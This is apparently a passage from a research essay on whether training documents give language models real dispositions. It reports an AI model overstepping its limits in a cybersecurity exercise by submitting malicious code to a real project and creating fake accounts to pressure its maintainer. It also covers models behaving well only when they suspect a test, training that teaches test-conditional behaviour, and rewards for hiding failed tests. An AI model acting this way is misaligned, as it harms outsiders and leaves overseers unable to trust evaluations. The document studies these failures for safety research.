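A model's answers about its values can be a very misleading guide to what it will do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (summarised in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026), Järviniemi, Souly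 and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked after calling the attack harmful. Anthropic says it has trained its production models on value-laden documents since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably learned from such documents too, but it still acted against its own stated judgement.

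Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 similar simulated scenarios, and newer Claude models did much better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement reflects better values.

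This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can produce exactly the scores that a disposition would. Suppose that model A behaves well 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't, while model B behaves well 88% of the time regardless. If A suspects a test in 80% of the test scenarios, it scores

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88,$$

the same as B. In real use, where A might suspect a test only 5% of the time, it behaves well in about 62% of cases and B still in 88%. Adding more scenarios doesn't help if A recognises those as well. On the persona view, A is also playing a consistent character, but the character is one who behaves well under observation.

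Training documents can teach a model to behave differently when it is being evaluated. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on texts stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but documents about AI systems that behave well during safety tests could accidentally teach a model to behave well only when tested.

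A low rate of misconduct can also come from lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles rather than harm to others. Awareness of being tested can bias results the other way, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may take actions it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even then, because Mythos 5 had also said its targets were simulated when they were real.

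### An experiment that would separate the two

The two hypotheses make different predictions, and an experiment of moderate size could test them. It would use one value that is easy to observe, such as owning up to mistakes, and a base model of about 32 billion parameters, large enough to work with tools. Researchers would take 400 stories like the one about Tamsin, the bookkeeping AI, each about 500 tokens long, and midtrain three groups of models:

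- The *copies* group sees each story 100 times in identical form.
- The *restatements* group sees each story retold in 100 ways, with new names, wording, order of events and format.
- The *neutral* group sees 40,000 different texts about AI systems doing the same kinds of work, none of which mentions how an AI deals with a mistake.

Each set is 20 million tokens, or 1% of a two-billion-token stage that is otherwise identical. The neutral texts are about AI so that the comparison also controls for any effect of simply making AI more salient. None of the stories should involve tests or monitoring, because these might teach the model evaluation awareness.

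Each group needs several models trained with different random seeds, but most of the studies so far relied on single runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With five runs in each group, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

After identical post-training, all the models would take a series of tests that differ more and more from the stories. The researchers would set the order beforehand by counting how many features differ from the training text: the subject, the format, the AI's name, and whether the model describes an action or carries it out. People who haven't read the stories should write the scenarios. The tasks should be hard enough that the neutral group owns up only about half the time, which leaves room for the stories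 to make a difference.

In the most distant test, the model has an unfamiliar name and accidentally deletes a column while cleaning a customer database. Nobody asks whether anything went wrong. In some versions, the instructions include a small or large bonus for an error-free run. In others, a colleague spends four turns arguing that reporting the deletion would only cause trouble. The researchers would then train every model further, once on mathematics and code, and once on coding tasks that reward hiding a failed test more than reporting it. They would repeat the measurements after each.

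The table gives the predicted advantage over the neutral group.

| Test | If the stories taught mimicry | If they taught a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a training story | Large | Large |
| Two-option question about a bookkeeping AI | Large | Large |
| Admitting an error in a chat about gardening | Small | Most of it remains |
| Reporting the deleted column | None | Most of it remains |
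| The same with a bonus or a persuasive colleague | None | Shrinks gradually as the pressure grows |
| Deleted column, after mathematics and code | None | About the same as before |
| Deleted column, during training that rewards hiding failures | None | Lasts for a while, then shrinks |

The first two rows can't distinguish between the hypotheses, and much of the published evidence comes from tests like the second. The deleted column is the first test for which the hypotheses predict clearly different results. A model might also do well there because it suspects it is being tested, so the researchers should check its reasoning for signs of this and ask it afterwards what it thought the task was for. They should also replay real work sessions, which are harder to recognise as tests. If the advantage is large in staged scenarios but disappears in the replays, evaluation awareness is the more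 likely explanation.

The work on invented biographies and implanted beliefs suggests that copies will produce mimicry, while restatements will produce something closer to a disposition. But copies might do just as well if the base model already finds it plausible that an AI would own up, as happened with the more plausible claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. If neither group beats the neutral one on the deleted column, the stories taught only mimicry at this dose. A fourth group, with 40,000 separate stories instead of 400 retold ones, would show whether the model needs varied situations as well as varied wording.

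The documents would cost very little, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for a set of this size. Midtraining 15 models would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations per second. That is a fifth of what Tice and colleagues needed to pretrain one of their models. Post-training and testing would add to the total. With this much compute, the experiment could test only text added in midtraining, because testing an earlier start would mean pretraining each group from scratch.
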